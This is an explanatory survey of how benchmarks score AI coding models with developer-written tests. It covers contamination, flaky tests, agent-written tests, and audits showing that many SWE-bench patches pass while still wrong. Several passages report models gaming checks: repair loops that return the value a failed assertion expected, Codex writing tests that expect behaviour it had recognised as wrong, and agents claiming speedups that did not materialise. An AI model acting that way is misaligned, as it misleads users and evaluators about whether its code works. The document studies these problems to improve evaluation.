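Adding model-written tests keeps projects that a coverage filter would remove, but it means that AI-generated code is judged partly by tests a model wrote. Yang and colleagues kept a new test only if it passed on the existing code, so if that code has a bug, a new test may pass only when the bug is present. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the models they evaluated, and it may have an advantage on tests that reflect its own assumptions.

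### Good projects are likely training data

Selecting repositories by stars, working builds, large test suites and high coverage favours established projects. Models are also most likely to have trained on these projects, because they have been public for longer and other people copy their code more often. In the RefactorAssist selection, 4,963 of the 9,410 repositories, or 53%, appeared by name in a single training dataset, so a benchmark that excludes known training data can lose more than half of its candidates. Cordeiro and colleagues don't say how many of those 4,963 had 1,000 tests, so we can't tell from this figure whether well-tested projects are more likely than others to appear in training data.

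Reusing projects from older benchmarks increases the risk that models have already seen them, because those projects have had more time to be included in training data. PolyCodeEval took 18 of its 58 repositories from two earlier benchmarks.

Models are less likely to have seen new repositories, but these have had less time to build up tests. *RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses 61 Python projects created after December 2024, each with more than 10 stars. Experienced programmers wrote a new suite of about 50 tests for each project. This is a reasonable solution, but it gives up the ready-made tests that make mined benchmarks attractive.

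Donato and colleagues compromised by taking new methods from old projects. The methods are too recent to be in the training data, and the projects have had years to develop their tests. The model may still have seen the rest of a project, including similar methods and the developers' usual way of writing them.

### Keeping old tasks running

A benchmark can stop working even if nobody changes it, because the repositories it depends on can disappear when their owners delete them or make them private. Maj and colleagues found that 17% of the addresses in a large index of GitHub projects were dead, and one project vanished while they were downloading it. Owners can also rewrite a repository's history, so a link to a particular commit may stop working. A benchmark should therefore keep its own snapshot of each repository.

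Dependencies are the next problem, because many projects name the libraries they need without giving exact versions, and the installer then fetches the newest ones. If a library's developers have since removed a function the project uses, the build or the tests fail even though the project's own code hasn't changed. Badertdinov and colleagues therefore record the exact version of every package once an installation works.

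They also store each working installation as a container image, which packages the project with its libraries and the system files it needs. Evaluators have to keep the finished image because, if they rebuild it later from the instructions alone, they may download different libraries.

Even in a container, a test's result can change over time, because the test may contact a website that later closes or depend on the date. A test that asserts `not is_leap(date.today().year)` will pass throughout 2026 and 2027 and fail on 1 January 2028. Results can also vary with machine speed, because a test that finishes in 590 seconds on one machine may exceed a 600-second limit on a slower one.

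Some tests, called flaky tests, pass or fail at random on the same code. The cause is often timing, as when a test checks a result before a background task has finished. Flaky tests can end up in a benchmark because they look like fail-to-pass tests. Suppose a test passes half the time regardless of the code. If researchers run it once before applying the reference solution and once after, it has a 1 in 4 chance of failing and then passing. If they run the pair three times and require a failure followed by a pass each time, the chance falls to 1 in 64.

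Rare failures matter as well. If each of the 51 pass-to-pass tests in the median SWE-bench task fails at random just once in 1,000 runs, independently of the others, the chance that correct code passes all of them is

$$0.999^{51} \approx 0.95$$

so about 5% of correct answers would fail. Evaluators can find many such tests by running the reference solution repeatedly and removing any test that ever fails. The same procedure finds tasks that have broken for other reasons.

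Repairing or expanding a benchmark changes it, so scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable. The part of SWE-bench-Live that covers languages other than Python has 1,077 tasks from 431 repositories, drawn from periods in 2025 and 2026. Researchers should therefore report the exact release with each published score, and each release should stay available so that others can repeat the test.

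### Do people still write the tests?

Coding agents now write tests as well as code. Milanese and colleagues cite a survey of 128,018 active GitHub repositories in which 22–29% showed traces of coding agents in February 2026. The share of tests that agents write is harder to pin down, and estimates depend on what researchers count:

- *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) attributes 7% of commits containing tests to agents, and 17% in repositories created in 2025.
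- *Testing with AI Agents* (2026) examined ten TypeScript projects and puts the share of test additions at 10–15% in typical projects, but at 100% in one of them.
- Milanese and colleagues counted 397,021 new test methods in Java projects, of which 130,067, or 33%, came from pull requests with signs of an agent.

The last figure is high partly because Milanese and colleagues included only repositories with at least ten such pull requests. They identified agents from traces such as branch names, labels and co-author lines. Developers who paste in code from a chatbot leave no such traces, so some of the "human" tests in the study came from models. The opposite error also occurs, since a developer may have written the tests in a pull request that an agent helped with.

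Software that tries to recognise AI-written code from the text alone is not yet a solution. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, ran such a detector on eight active projects, and the share of code it flagged fell between 2021 and 2025. Over the same years, AI coding tools went from a novelty to widespread use, with 90% of developers in one large survey saying they used them, so the detector probably was not measuring AI use. Ji and colleagues had no code of known origin from these projects to check the detector against, and they used a default threshold from earlier work.

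The detector often flagged tests as AI-written. This may be because many detectors flag text that a language model can easily predict, and tests are repetitive even when people write them. It could also mean that developers leave tests to AI, but the first explanation is simpler.

A test's age is a better guide to whether a person wrote it. In the data that Milanese and colleagues collected, pull requests with agent traces became common only in mid-2025. People therefore wrote nearly all the tests in Methods2Test and SWE-bench, which date from 2022 and 2023. It is no longer safe to assume that people wrote the tests for tasks from 2026, which are also the tasks today's models are least likely to have trained on.

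Agents' tests aren't clearly worse than other tests. Milanese and colleagues found that the two were structurally similar in most respects, and that agents' tests more often checked the result explicitly. In the 95 projects the researchers could build, they found no difference in how well the tests covered the code that changed with them. In pull requests that contained only tests, agents' tests covered 11 percentage points less of the classes they exercised, but this result comes from just 11 repositories.

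A greater risk for a benchmark is that an agent may write both the code and the test from the same misunderstanding. Suppose an issue in the shop project asks for "10 off", meaning 10%, and the agent takes it to mean 10 pence. Its code will pass its test. If the maintainers miss the mistake and merge both, the wrong code becomes the reference solution, and a model that understands the request correctly will fail the test.

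## What are models asked to do, and how are they scored?

Researchers can build several tasks from the same method and its tests. They can ask a model to clean up the method or fix a bug in an earlier version of it. They can also delete the method or its tests and ask the model to write new ones. A passing test means something slightly different in each task.

### Rewriting a method without changing what it does

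Existing tests suit refactoring better than any other task because the new code should behave as the old code did. The model can read the working code to see what is required, and the tests already pass on that code. Old tests can't check the behaviour of a new feature, so the benchmark has to use tests that developers wrote alongside their own version. Correct answers like `leap_year` can fail these tests.

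The old code also lets researchers check answers beyond the tests. Suppose a model rewrites the line in the shop's `discount` method:

```java
pence -= pence * percent / 100;          // old
pence = pence * (100 - percent) / 100;   // new
```

The two lines look equivalent but can give different prices, because Java drops the remainder when it divides whole numbers. For a basket of 199 pence, the old line returns 180 and the new one returns 179. `tenPercentOff` passes with either line because it tests a basket of 200 pence, for which both return 180. A script could run both versions on thousands of baskets and report every difference, without anyone deciding what the right price is.

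Cordeiro and colleagues relied on the developers' tests alone. They asked four models, all now old, to refactor code from their ten Java projects, then compiled each answer and ran the associated tests. A model could pass every test by returning the original code unchanged, so they also ran RefactoringMiner, a tool that compares two versions of a file and lists the refactorings it finds. They left out any answer in which it found none, so a model was not penalized for leaving difficult methods unchanged.

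GPT-4o had the best first-attempt pass rate, with a median of 80.8% across the projects. Claude Sonnet reached 77.2%, Qwen2.5-Coder 73.1% and StarCoder2 66.1%. Adding up to five worked examples to the prompt made no significant difference. One of the researchers then read 300 failures and sorted them by cause:

| Cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Misunderstood context or invented code | 24.3% |
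| Incorrect or inconsistent renaming | 15.3% |
| Added functions or variables | 13.7% |
| Incomplete code | 11.3% |
| Syntax and structural errors | 9.7% |
| Unhandled edge cases | 9.0% |
| Wrong data types | 8.7% |
| Variables out of scope or in conflict | 8.0% |

In many of these cases, the code doesn't fit into the project at all, which almost any test would reveal. The lost penny in the `discount` example is harder to catch, because a test has to use a basket that triggers the error.

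### Using the same tests for repair and for the final score

Cordeiro and colleagues built RefactorAssist to repair the failures. They tried it on the refactorings by StarCoder2, of which 68.4% passed at first when pooled across all projects. It works in two stages:

1. Fixed rules restore missing imports, close unmatched brackets and correct simple type errors, without using a language model. This raised the pass rate to 80.3%.
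2. If the code still fails, GPT-4o reads the error messages and the changes, then explains what went wrong. StarCoder2 writes a repair, and the system runs the tests again. This repeats until the tests pass or ten rounds are over. The pass rate rose to 85.1% after one round, 89.7% after three and 93.4% after ten.

The best version of the second stage brought the total to 94.2%. Much of the improvement came from GPT-4o's explanations. With them, the system repaired 70.8% of the failures left after the first stage, compared with 39.7% when StarCoder2 had only the error messages and the changes.

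The tests that guided the repairs also produced the final score, and Cordeiro and colleagues report no separate set of tests. The 93.4% is therefore the share of refactorings that RefactorAssist could get past the project's tests. That is useful to a developer who has the same tests and wants code that passes them. It probably overstates how many refactorings preserve the old behaviour, because each extra round gives wrong code another chance to slip through. If a wrong version has a 5% chance of passing, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of ten wrong versions passes is

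$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

The real repairs aren't independent guesses, because a failed assertion often reports the value it expected, and the model can adjust the code to return that value without fixing the underlying mistake. The model can also undo the refactoring, since the record of changes contains the original lines. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the RefactoringMiner check only for first attempts, so a repair that restored the old code might count as a success.

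This problem mostly affects the second stage. The rules in the first stage don't use the content of the test results, so the rise from 68.4% to 80.3% is better evidence of improvement. For the second stage, the researchers could have held back some tests for the final score, or compared the old and new code on fresh inputs.

### Writing a method from its description

When researchers delete a method and ask for a new one, the model no longer has the old behaviour to copy. Donato and colleagues gave GPT-4o each method's signature (its name, inputs and type of result), its Javadoc and the rest of its class. They called an answer invalid if it didn't compile and incorrect if it compiled but failed a test. They called the rest "plausible", a term that Qi and colleagues introduced in research on automatic bug repair, according to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025).

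The study mainly examined how much two settings, temperature and top-p, matter. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each possible next token has a probability. At temperature 0, the model nearly always takes the most likely token, and higher values give unlikely ones a better chance. Top-p limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Donato and colleagues collected 27,400 answers for their 548 methods.

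Temperature hardly affected the share of single answers that were plausible, which was 36.4% at temperature 0 and 37.7% at 2, the highest value. Over ten attempts, however, the model solved more of the methods at least once at higher temperatures. At temperature 0 it tended to repeat its mistakes, and it failed all ten attempts at a short method that checks whether a table's rows differ in length.

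Top-p had a larger effect. These are the results at temperature 1.2:

| Top-p | Did not compile | Compiled but failed a test | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 49.7% | 12.7% | 37.6% |
| 0.5 | 42.6% | 17.4% | 40.0% |
| 0 | 36.3% | 14.4% | 49.3% |

Most failures were code that didn't compile, so the developers' tests never ran on it. Among the answers that compiled, 75% passed at a top-p of 0.95 and 77% at 0. The lower setting therefore helped mainly by producing more code that compiled, and the pass rate alone doesn't show this.

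Donato and colleagues recommend a temperature of 1.2, a top-p of 0 and five attempts. This is hard to reconcile with how top-p works. At 0, the model should always choose the most likely token, so temperature should make no difference and repeated attempts should be nearly identical. Yet they found that repeated attempts at this setting solved many more methods. The experiment should be repeated on another model before anyone relies on the advice.

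GPT-4o's best result here, 49.3%, is well below its 80.8% on refactoring. The projects and prompts were different, but one would expect a lower score when the model has no working code to start from.

More recent models also have trouble with this task when they see too little of the project. In PolyCodeEval, Yang and colleagues asked models to write 2,324 functions from real repositories. GPT-5.4 got 48.8% of them right when prompted directly, and 71.7% with RepoCoder, a method that searches the repository for relevant code and adds it to the prompt. Scores on this task therefore depend partly on how well the relevant code is retrieved.

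### Resolving a reported issue

In SWE-bench and its successors, the model has to find the relevant code and change it without seeing the tests used to score its fix. Scores have risen quickly since the first 1.96% on the full benchmark. LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Verified* lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% on the 500-task Verified version.

Because the official tests are hidden, many systems write their own test from the issue and use it to improve their fix. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measures what goes wrong when a system relies on tests it can see, using 449 tasks. One existing tool wrote a fix for each issue and another wrote a test, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the fix failed the test, the model could revise either of them, for up to 15 rounds.

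One task came from Django, a Python tool for building websites. A user reported that its administration page displayed stored data as `{'foo': 'bar'}`, with Python's single quotes instead of JSON's double quotes. The first fix failed the generated test, which checked only this example. The revised fix converted the value to JSON directly and passed. The developers' hidden test also included a value that JSON can't represent, which the page should display in its Python form. The revised fix failed that test because it displayed the placeholder for an empty value instead.

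Ahmed and colleagues found that fixes often passed the generated test but failed the official tests. The first fix passed the generated test in 229 tasks, and 50 of those fixes (22%) failed the official tests. In the other 220 tasks, revisions produced 22 more fixes that passed the generated test, but 14 of them (64%) failed the official tests. One of the eight that passed had already been correct before it was revised, and revisions broke two other correct fixes, so revising resolved only five more issues overall.

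RefactorAssist probably has a milder version of this problem because developers wrote its tests, whereas the generated tests in Ahmed and colleagues' study could be wrong as well as incomplete. When the researchers instead gave the model the developers' tests for the issue, 223 fixes passed them and only 13 of those (5.8%) broke older tests. But most of the 223 had needed no revision, so 5.8% may underestimate the rate for code that has been through several rounds of repair.

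Generated tests can still help choose between finished fixes. In *SWT-Bench*, a coding agent called SWE-agent wrote both fixes and tests, and the researchers kept only the fixes that passed the agent's own tests. Of these, 47.8% were correct, more than double the share without the filter, but the filter also removed 80% of the correct fixes.

### Writing the tests

When the model's job is to write tests, the developers' tests can serve as a model answer. Early benchmarks scored a generated test by how closely its text matched the developers' version, using BLEU or ROUGE, another measure of shared words. This works as badly for tests as it does for code. Here is a good test of `is_leap` that looks nothing like the original:

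```python
def test_century_rule():
    expected = {1900: False, 2000: True, 2023: False}
    for year, answer in expected.items():
        assert is_leap(year) == answer
```

It detects all four faults listed earlier, while the developer's test detects two. A copy of the developer's test with `assert is_leap(2024)` changed to `assert not is_leap(2024)` would get a much better similarity score, even though it fails on correct code.

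Newer benchmarks run the generated tests and use the developers' tests as a baseline. In *TestGenEval*, Jain, Synnaeve and Rozière (2024) took 1,210 pairs of code and test files from the SWE-bench repositories. They gave a model the code file, asked for a full set of tests, and measured the tests' coverage and mutation score. GPT-4o did best, with average coverage of 35.2% and a mutation score of 18.8%, while the developers' files had a median coverage of 60.4%. All of GPT-4o's tests for a file passed in only 7.5% of cases.

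Coding agents have since overtaken that kind of baseline. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, deleted the developers' tests from 240 projects in Python, C++ and Rust and had three agents write new ones:

| Author of the tests | Line coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 92.6% | 81.8% |
| Cursor | 91.3% | 77.6% |
| Codex | 87.3% | 72.4% |
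| The project's developers | 76.2% | 62.5% |

The agents lead partly because they wrote more tests. Each of the developers' tests covered 8.5 lines on average, compared with 2.2 for each of Claude Code's. The lead is also smaller on larger projects, and on the largest, with 5,000 to 10,000 lines of code, Codex roughly matched the developers. Still, a benchmark that treats the developers' tests as the best possible answer would now score some better test suites as worse.

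Coverage and mutation score also don't show whether a test expects the right behaviour. Both studies, like the team behind PolyCodeEval, counted only tests that pass on the existing code, even if that code is wrong. If the shop's `discount` still had its old bug, a correct test would fail and not be counted, while a test that expects the wrong result, 190 pence, would add to the coverage. Pasternak and colleagues examined 675 Codex runs and found faulty expectations in 11.1% of them. In some of these, the agent had recognised a behaviour as wrong and written a test that expected it anyway.

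In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 models write about 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs, working once from the buggy version and once from the corrected one. When the models saw correct code, mutation score and some coverage measures were useful for comparing how well different models' tests caught the real bugs. When they saw the buggy code, coverage was no longer reliable for this comparison. Mutation score can't be used in that case because it requires tests that pass on the code, which rules out the tests that reveal the bug.

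*SWT-Bench* avoids the problem by running the model's tests against the developers' fix. The model reads an issue and writes tests. At least one must fail on the original code and pass on the fixed code, and none may fail on the fixed code. The tests don't have to resemble the developers' own. The best method in 2024 succeeded on 18.5% of the issues. Microsoft's *Test Generation* leaderboard applies the same idea to AL, a language for business software, and lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 60.4%.

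A fail-to-pass test proves only that the old and new versions of the code behave differently in some way. *PR-Aware Automated Unit Test Generation* (Haratian, Akar and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with EvoSuite, an older tool that searches for high-coverage tests without using a language model. EvoSuite had no description of the change and generated its tests from the new version of the code. It still produced a fail-to-pass test for 36% of 353 pull requests, while GPT-4o did so for 13%, largely because many of GPT-4o's tests didn't compile. EvoSuite's tests record whatever the new code does, so they would also have passed if the change had been a mistake.

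Researchers can test whether a model can work out the right behaviour for itself by withholding the code and providing only a written specification. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) does this for 165 applications and runs the model's tests against mutants, which are faulty versions of the program that each violate one stated requirement. The strongest agent's tests caught only just over half of the mutants. Giving agents a working copy of the program did not help, which suggests that their main difficulty was choosing what to test.

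### The tasks compared

| Task | What the model sees | What is hidden | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a method | The working code | The tests, at least until the first attempt fails | The code has changed and all associated tests pass |
| Write a method | Its signature and description, and some surrounding code | The original body and the tests | The code compiles and all tests pass |
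| Resolve an issue | The issue and the repository before the fix | The reference solution and the tests that came with it | All fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass |
| Write tests for existing code | The code | The developers' tests | High coverage and mutation score, often compared with the developers' tests |
| Write tests for an issue | The issue and the repository before the fix | The reference solution and the developers' new tests | At least one test goes from fail to pass, and none fails on the fixed code |

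## How often do human-written tests pass wrong code?

For most of these tasks, passing the tests is the only evidence that a model succeeded, so any wrong code that passes raises the model's score. Researchers have studied this problem most in SWE-bench Verified. Most estimates are that between 8% and 20% of the patches (proposed sets of changes to a program) that pass its tests are wrong. The range is wide mainly because it is often unclear what counts as wrong.

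### How a mistake gets through

Tests miss a mistake either because they never run the faulty code or because they run it without checking the result that the mistake affects.

In django-11276, a task from the website-building tool Django, the problem is code that the tests don't run. Django's `escape` function takes characters that have a special meaning in web pages and replaces them with codes. The issue asked for a change to those codes, so that an apostrophe, for example, would become `&#x27;` instead of `&#39;`. Another function, `urlize`, turns web addresses in a text into links. If the text is already escaped, `urlize` first converts the codes back into ordinary characters. The old version recognised only the old codes, so the developers changed both functions.

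A coding agent called Trae changed only `escape`. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, use a simplified version of the task to show why its patch passed:

```python
# The developers' test passes with either patch
assert escape(text) == text_with_new_codes

# An added test fails with Trae's patch
assert urlize(address_with_new_codes) == correct_link
```

With Trae's patch, `urlize` still looks for `&#39;`, so it builds the link from an address with `&#x27;` left in it. The developers' test can't detect this because it never calls `urlize`.

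In another Django task, the tests run the right code but check too little. The task concerns `Paginator`, which splits a long list into pages. After the fix, looping over a `Paginator` should yield `Page` objects, but the test converts each result to a list and compares only the contents. Code that yields plain lists also passes, although other parts of a program may need the `Page` objects.

A test can also run the faulty line with an input that hides the fault. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the developers tested with numbers that give the same answer whether the decimals are rounded or cut off. The shop's `tenPercentOff` test missed the lost penny for the same reason.

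Li, Xu and colleagues examined 77 tasks whose tests passed a faulty version of the reference solution. In 43 of them the tests covered too few inputs, and in 15 they did not run a code path that the fix had changed. In 13 the assertions were too weak, and in 6 the tests did not account for the environment, such as a password already stored on the machine.

Developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change, as OpenAI points out, and they can also read the code, so tests that pass wrong code don't mean the developers were careless. A benchmark, however, uses the same tests to judge hundreds of patches the developers never saw.

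### Running all the developers' tests

*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes an early manual check of 251 patches from SWE-agent with GPT-4, an old model. Of these patches, 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined a larger set of 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified.

The researchers first ran every test file in each repository, not just the edited ones that the benchmark uses. This exposed 68 patches (7.8%) that failed a test the reference solution passed. One of them changed how Django encodes session data in an old format, which made an existing test of the matching decoder fail. Without the 68 patches, the agents' scores fell by 4.5 percentage points on average.

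This is the most reliable figure available, because developers wrote the tests and no model helped judge the results. Wang and colleagues also reran the relevant tests 20 times on the reference solution to exclude flaky ones, and ignored failures that concerned only formatting. A few of the remaining tests could still be brittle.

To look for mistakes that no developer's test would reveal, they built a tool called PatchDiff. It compares a model's patch with the reference solution as follows:

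1. It runs the existing tests and records which functions lead to the changed code. It selects up to ten functions that the tests call directly, starting with those closest to the change.
2. It shows GPT-4o-mini both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
3. It runs each new test 20 times with each patch. It keeps a test only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

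PatchDiff found a difference in 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). Running all the developers' tests had missed 215 of these.

Wang and colleagues then inspected 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. In a special mode, SymPy gave an error when creating ordinary points, wrongly reporting that they had imaginary coordinates. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers, but the agent switched it off in that mode, so SymPy accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

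One patch whose correctness was left undecided was meant to fix a crash in Matplotlib, a plotting library, when users saved certain figures to a file. The crash came from a link to the drawing canvas, which Python can't save. The agent's patch leaves the link empty when the figure is loaded again, while the developers' patch keeps it working. The issue doesn't specify whether the link should still work after loading.

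If the sample represents all 260 patches, the share of wrong code among the 877 is

$$\frac{\frac{22}{77} \times 260 + 23}{877} \approx 11\%$$

where 23 is the number of patches that failed a developers' test but showed no difference in PatchDiff. By this estimate the agents' scores were too high by 6.2 points according to the paper's abstract, or 6.4 according to its text. With only 77 patches in the sample, sampling error alone allows anything from about 8% to 14%. The undecided patches matter more. If all 51 were wrong, the same calculation would give 31%.

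### How researchers write stronger tests

Inspecting patches by hand has to be repeated for every new model, but added tests can be reused. Three projects have used language models to add tests to SWE-bench Verified.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to choose where to add new tests and to write them. They ran these tests on the reference solution and on patches that had passed the original tests. Whenever the results differed, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests were inadequate.

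One task required a curve-fitting function in seaborn, another plotting library, to handle missing data. The developers' test used data with values missing from both x and y. The new test used data with values missing only from x, and an IBM agent's patch failed it with an error.

The researchers found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks, and 92 of the 584 passing patches for those tasks were wrong. They also found that the benchmark's software misread test logs, for instance when a test's name and result were on different lines. Correcting this exposed 79 wrong patches, which brought the total to 169 after allowing for overlap. The log errors don't show a weakness in the developers' tests.

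UTBoost can find a gap in the tests only if some agent has already submitted a wrong patch that passes them. PROBE, a tool built by Li, Xu and colleagues, avoids this limitation by starting from the reference solution. In a form of mutation testing, it makes faulty variants of the solution, partly with fixed rules and partly by asking GPT-5-mini for plausible mistakes. If a variant passes the developers' tests, PROBE asks the model for a test that the reference solution passes and the variant fails.

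At least one variant passed the tests in 385 of the 500 tasks (77%). This shows that wrong code could pass, but models may never make those particular mistakes, and some variants may not be wrong at all. PROBE produced usable new tests for 211 tasks. When the researchers ran them on patches from ten leading agents, 329 patches that had previously passed failed, about 8.5% of the total.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write tests for the issue, then for lines near the change that those tests had not run. They then generated faulty variants of the code and added tests to reject them. Covering the extra lines increased the average drop in agents' scores only from 10.3 to 11.3 points, while the tests against faulty variants increased it to 14.6. This fits the finding by Li, Xu and colleagues that most weak tests run the relevant code without revealing the fault.

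Here are the results for SWE-bench Verified:

| Check | Passing patches examined | Rejected or estimated wrong | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers' tests | 877 from 3 agents | 68 (7.8%) | 4.5 points |
| PatchDiff and inspection by hand | The same 877 | About 97 (11%) | 6.2 or 6.4 points |
| UTBoost, including log corrections | Those of 45 agents | 169 | About 0.8 points |
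| PROBE | About 3,850 from 10 agents | 329 (8.5%) | 6.6 points |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041 from 30 agents | 2,184 (19.8%) | 14.6 points |

The result depends partly on the model that writes the tests. When Li, Xu and colleagues reran UTBoost with GPT-5-mini on their ten agents, scores fell by 2.4 points on average. In that comparison, UTBoost rejected 129 patches and PROBE rejected 329, with only 14 in common. Either each tool misses most of the wrong patches, or many of the rejections are mistakes.

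Harder tasks don't seem to come with better tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues also tried their method on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a newer and more difficult benchmark, where scores fell by 16.5 points.

### Does a different result mean a wrong one?

Adding tests to a fixed set of patches can only lower the scores, whether the tests are good or bad, so a large fall is not evidence that the new tests are right. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) review 33 studies and benchmarks in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* and argue that a patch that differs from the reference solution needs a closer look but is not necessarily wrong. Li, Xu and colleagues miss this distinction when they cite PatchDiff as showing that 29.6% of passing patches are "behaviorally incorrect". That figure is the share that behaved differently from the reference solution.

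The reference solution also contains choices that nobody asked for, such as the exact wording of an error message. If a model writes a test by observing what the reference does, it can turn these choices into requirements. Yu, Cao and colleagues checked their added tests for all 500 tasks and found this problem in 53. They rewrote those tests before calculating their main results. Excluding the 53 tasks cuts the number of rejected patches by nearly a quarter, from 2,184 to 1,683, and reduces the average fall in score from 14.6 to 11.2 points.

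Even the paper's opening example is open to dispute. The issue in django-10973 was a request for a new way to pass the database password to another program. The reference solution converts the password to text first, and 25 patches that omit this step fail a new test that uses a number as the password. Yu, Cao and colleagues don't mention numeric passwords in their summary of the issue. A maintainer might want Django to accept them, or might consider a number in that setting the user's mistake.

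Both teams tried to avoid tests that reject correct code. Yu, Cao and colleagues also generated variants they believed correct, and relaxed any test that rejected one. PROBE rewrites the reference solution without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables or replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop, and discards tests that fail on a rewritten version. This removes tests that depend on how the code is written, but not tests that depend on the reference solution's incidental behavior, because every rewritten version behaves the same way.

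PROBE relies on a language model to screen the tests. Li, Xu and colleagues also inspected 66 of the rejected patches by hand. They describe all 66 as wrong in their results but mention one ambiguous case in their discussion of limitations.

Reviewers can still disagree with the results of a stricter procedure. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), two families of language models judged patches without seeing the reference solution or the tests, and a patch counted as a false accept only if a concrete counterexample confirmed it. The researchers kept a new test only if the reference solution and every patch not judged wrong still passed it. When two of the researchers checked 15 patches labeled false accepts without knowing the verdicts, one judged 10 of them wrong and the other 12.

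Older research on Java fixes had a similar result. According to Wu and colleagues, generated tests flagged 16 of 257 patches that people had labelled correct. A second look found that 10 of those labels were wrong and the other 6 flags were false alarms.

Current models rarely write tests that accept every correct patch for a task and reject every incorrect one. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures this with 82,579 patches for 619 tasks. Wu and colleagues report that the best configuration succeeded on 9.2% of tasks. The benchmark uses the official tests to decide which patches are correct, so mistakes in those tests carry over into its labels.

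The best-supported estimate for the agents of 2024 and 2025 is that about one in ten patches that passed the tests were wrong. The 19.8% from SWE-ABS may be closer to the truth if its tests are sound, but no one has independently reviewed a large sample of the patches it rejected.

### Do the rankings change?

Weak tests inflate some agents' scores more than others, which can change the ranking. Under SWE-ABS, Trae with the model Doubao-Seed-Code fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth, while live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro fell from 77.4% to 65.4% but rose from second place to first. PROBE lowered its ten agents' scores by between 4.2 and 9.0 points, but the two agents tied for first place stayed there.

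The number of rank changes overstates the effect. All 30 agents changed places under SWE-ABS, but 24 also did when the same researchers applied UTBoost, which rejected only 105 of the 11,041 patches. Many agents are a task or two apart, so almost any correction reorders them. The correlation between the old and new rankings, where 1 means no change, is a better measure. It was 0.98 for UTBoost and 0.82 for SWE-ABS. The order therefore stays broadly the same, but a lead of one or two points on this benchmark is too small to rely on.

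None of these audits covers the newer models that score up to 95% on SWE-bench Verified. Wrong patches that pass the tests may be rarer with these models, or just harder to find.

### Would the maintainers merge it?

Maintainers can catch mistakes that tests miss, but they also judge whether code is readable and suits their project. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches by five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code.

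The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which had previously been merged, and accepted only 68%. METR used this as a baseline and divided each model's merge rate by it, so a model whose patches maintainers would merge on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, the merge rate was still 24 percentage points below the benchmark score on average, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

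Rejection didn't always mean that a passing patch was wrong. METR sorted the rejections into three main groups: patches that didn't fix the issue or had bugs, patches that broke other code, and patches of poor quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two groups are false accepts, because the tests were never meant to judge quality. Correctness and quality also varied separately between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

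The models worked under harder conditions than developers usually do, because they had only one attempt and couldn't revise their code in response to comments. METR believes better instructions could solve many of the quality problems.

Maintainers' judgments are also imperfect. They rejected 32% of the human patches, which shows how much opinions differ. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118. Maintainers also accept code that doesn't do its job. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches that coding agents claimed would make a program faster, and 9 of the patches either produced no significant speedup or slowed the program down.

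Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark that judges both the behaviour and the quality of code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 projects, with grading rules written by the projects' own maintainers. Tests check behaviour, limits on the files and lines changed check scope, and a language model reviews style. Some criteria are "blockers", which a maintainer would insist on before merging. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and other patches receive a weighted score.

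One task asks for a function called `LOG_WARNING` that prints all of a C++ program's warnings. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error stream:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

The patch produces exactly the output the maintainers wanted, so no test of the output could fail. It still fails a blocker because the second line will go to the wrong place if somebody later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text. The objection is sensible, but it concerns future maintenance rather than a present error.

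A low FrontierCode score can therefore reflect wrong behaviour, poor design or changes that go beyond the request. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks when the benchmark appeared in June 2026. By October, LLM Reference listed a top score of 54.6 on version 1.1. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

Lu and colleagues also claim an 81% improvement in accuracy over SWE-Bench Pro. They apply the figure to false accepts in one place and to false accepts and false rejects combined in another. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, which also makes the claim hard for outsiders to check.

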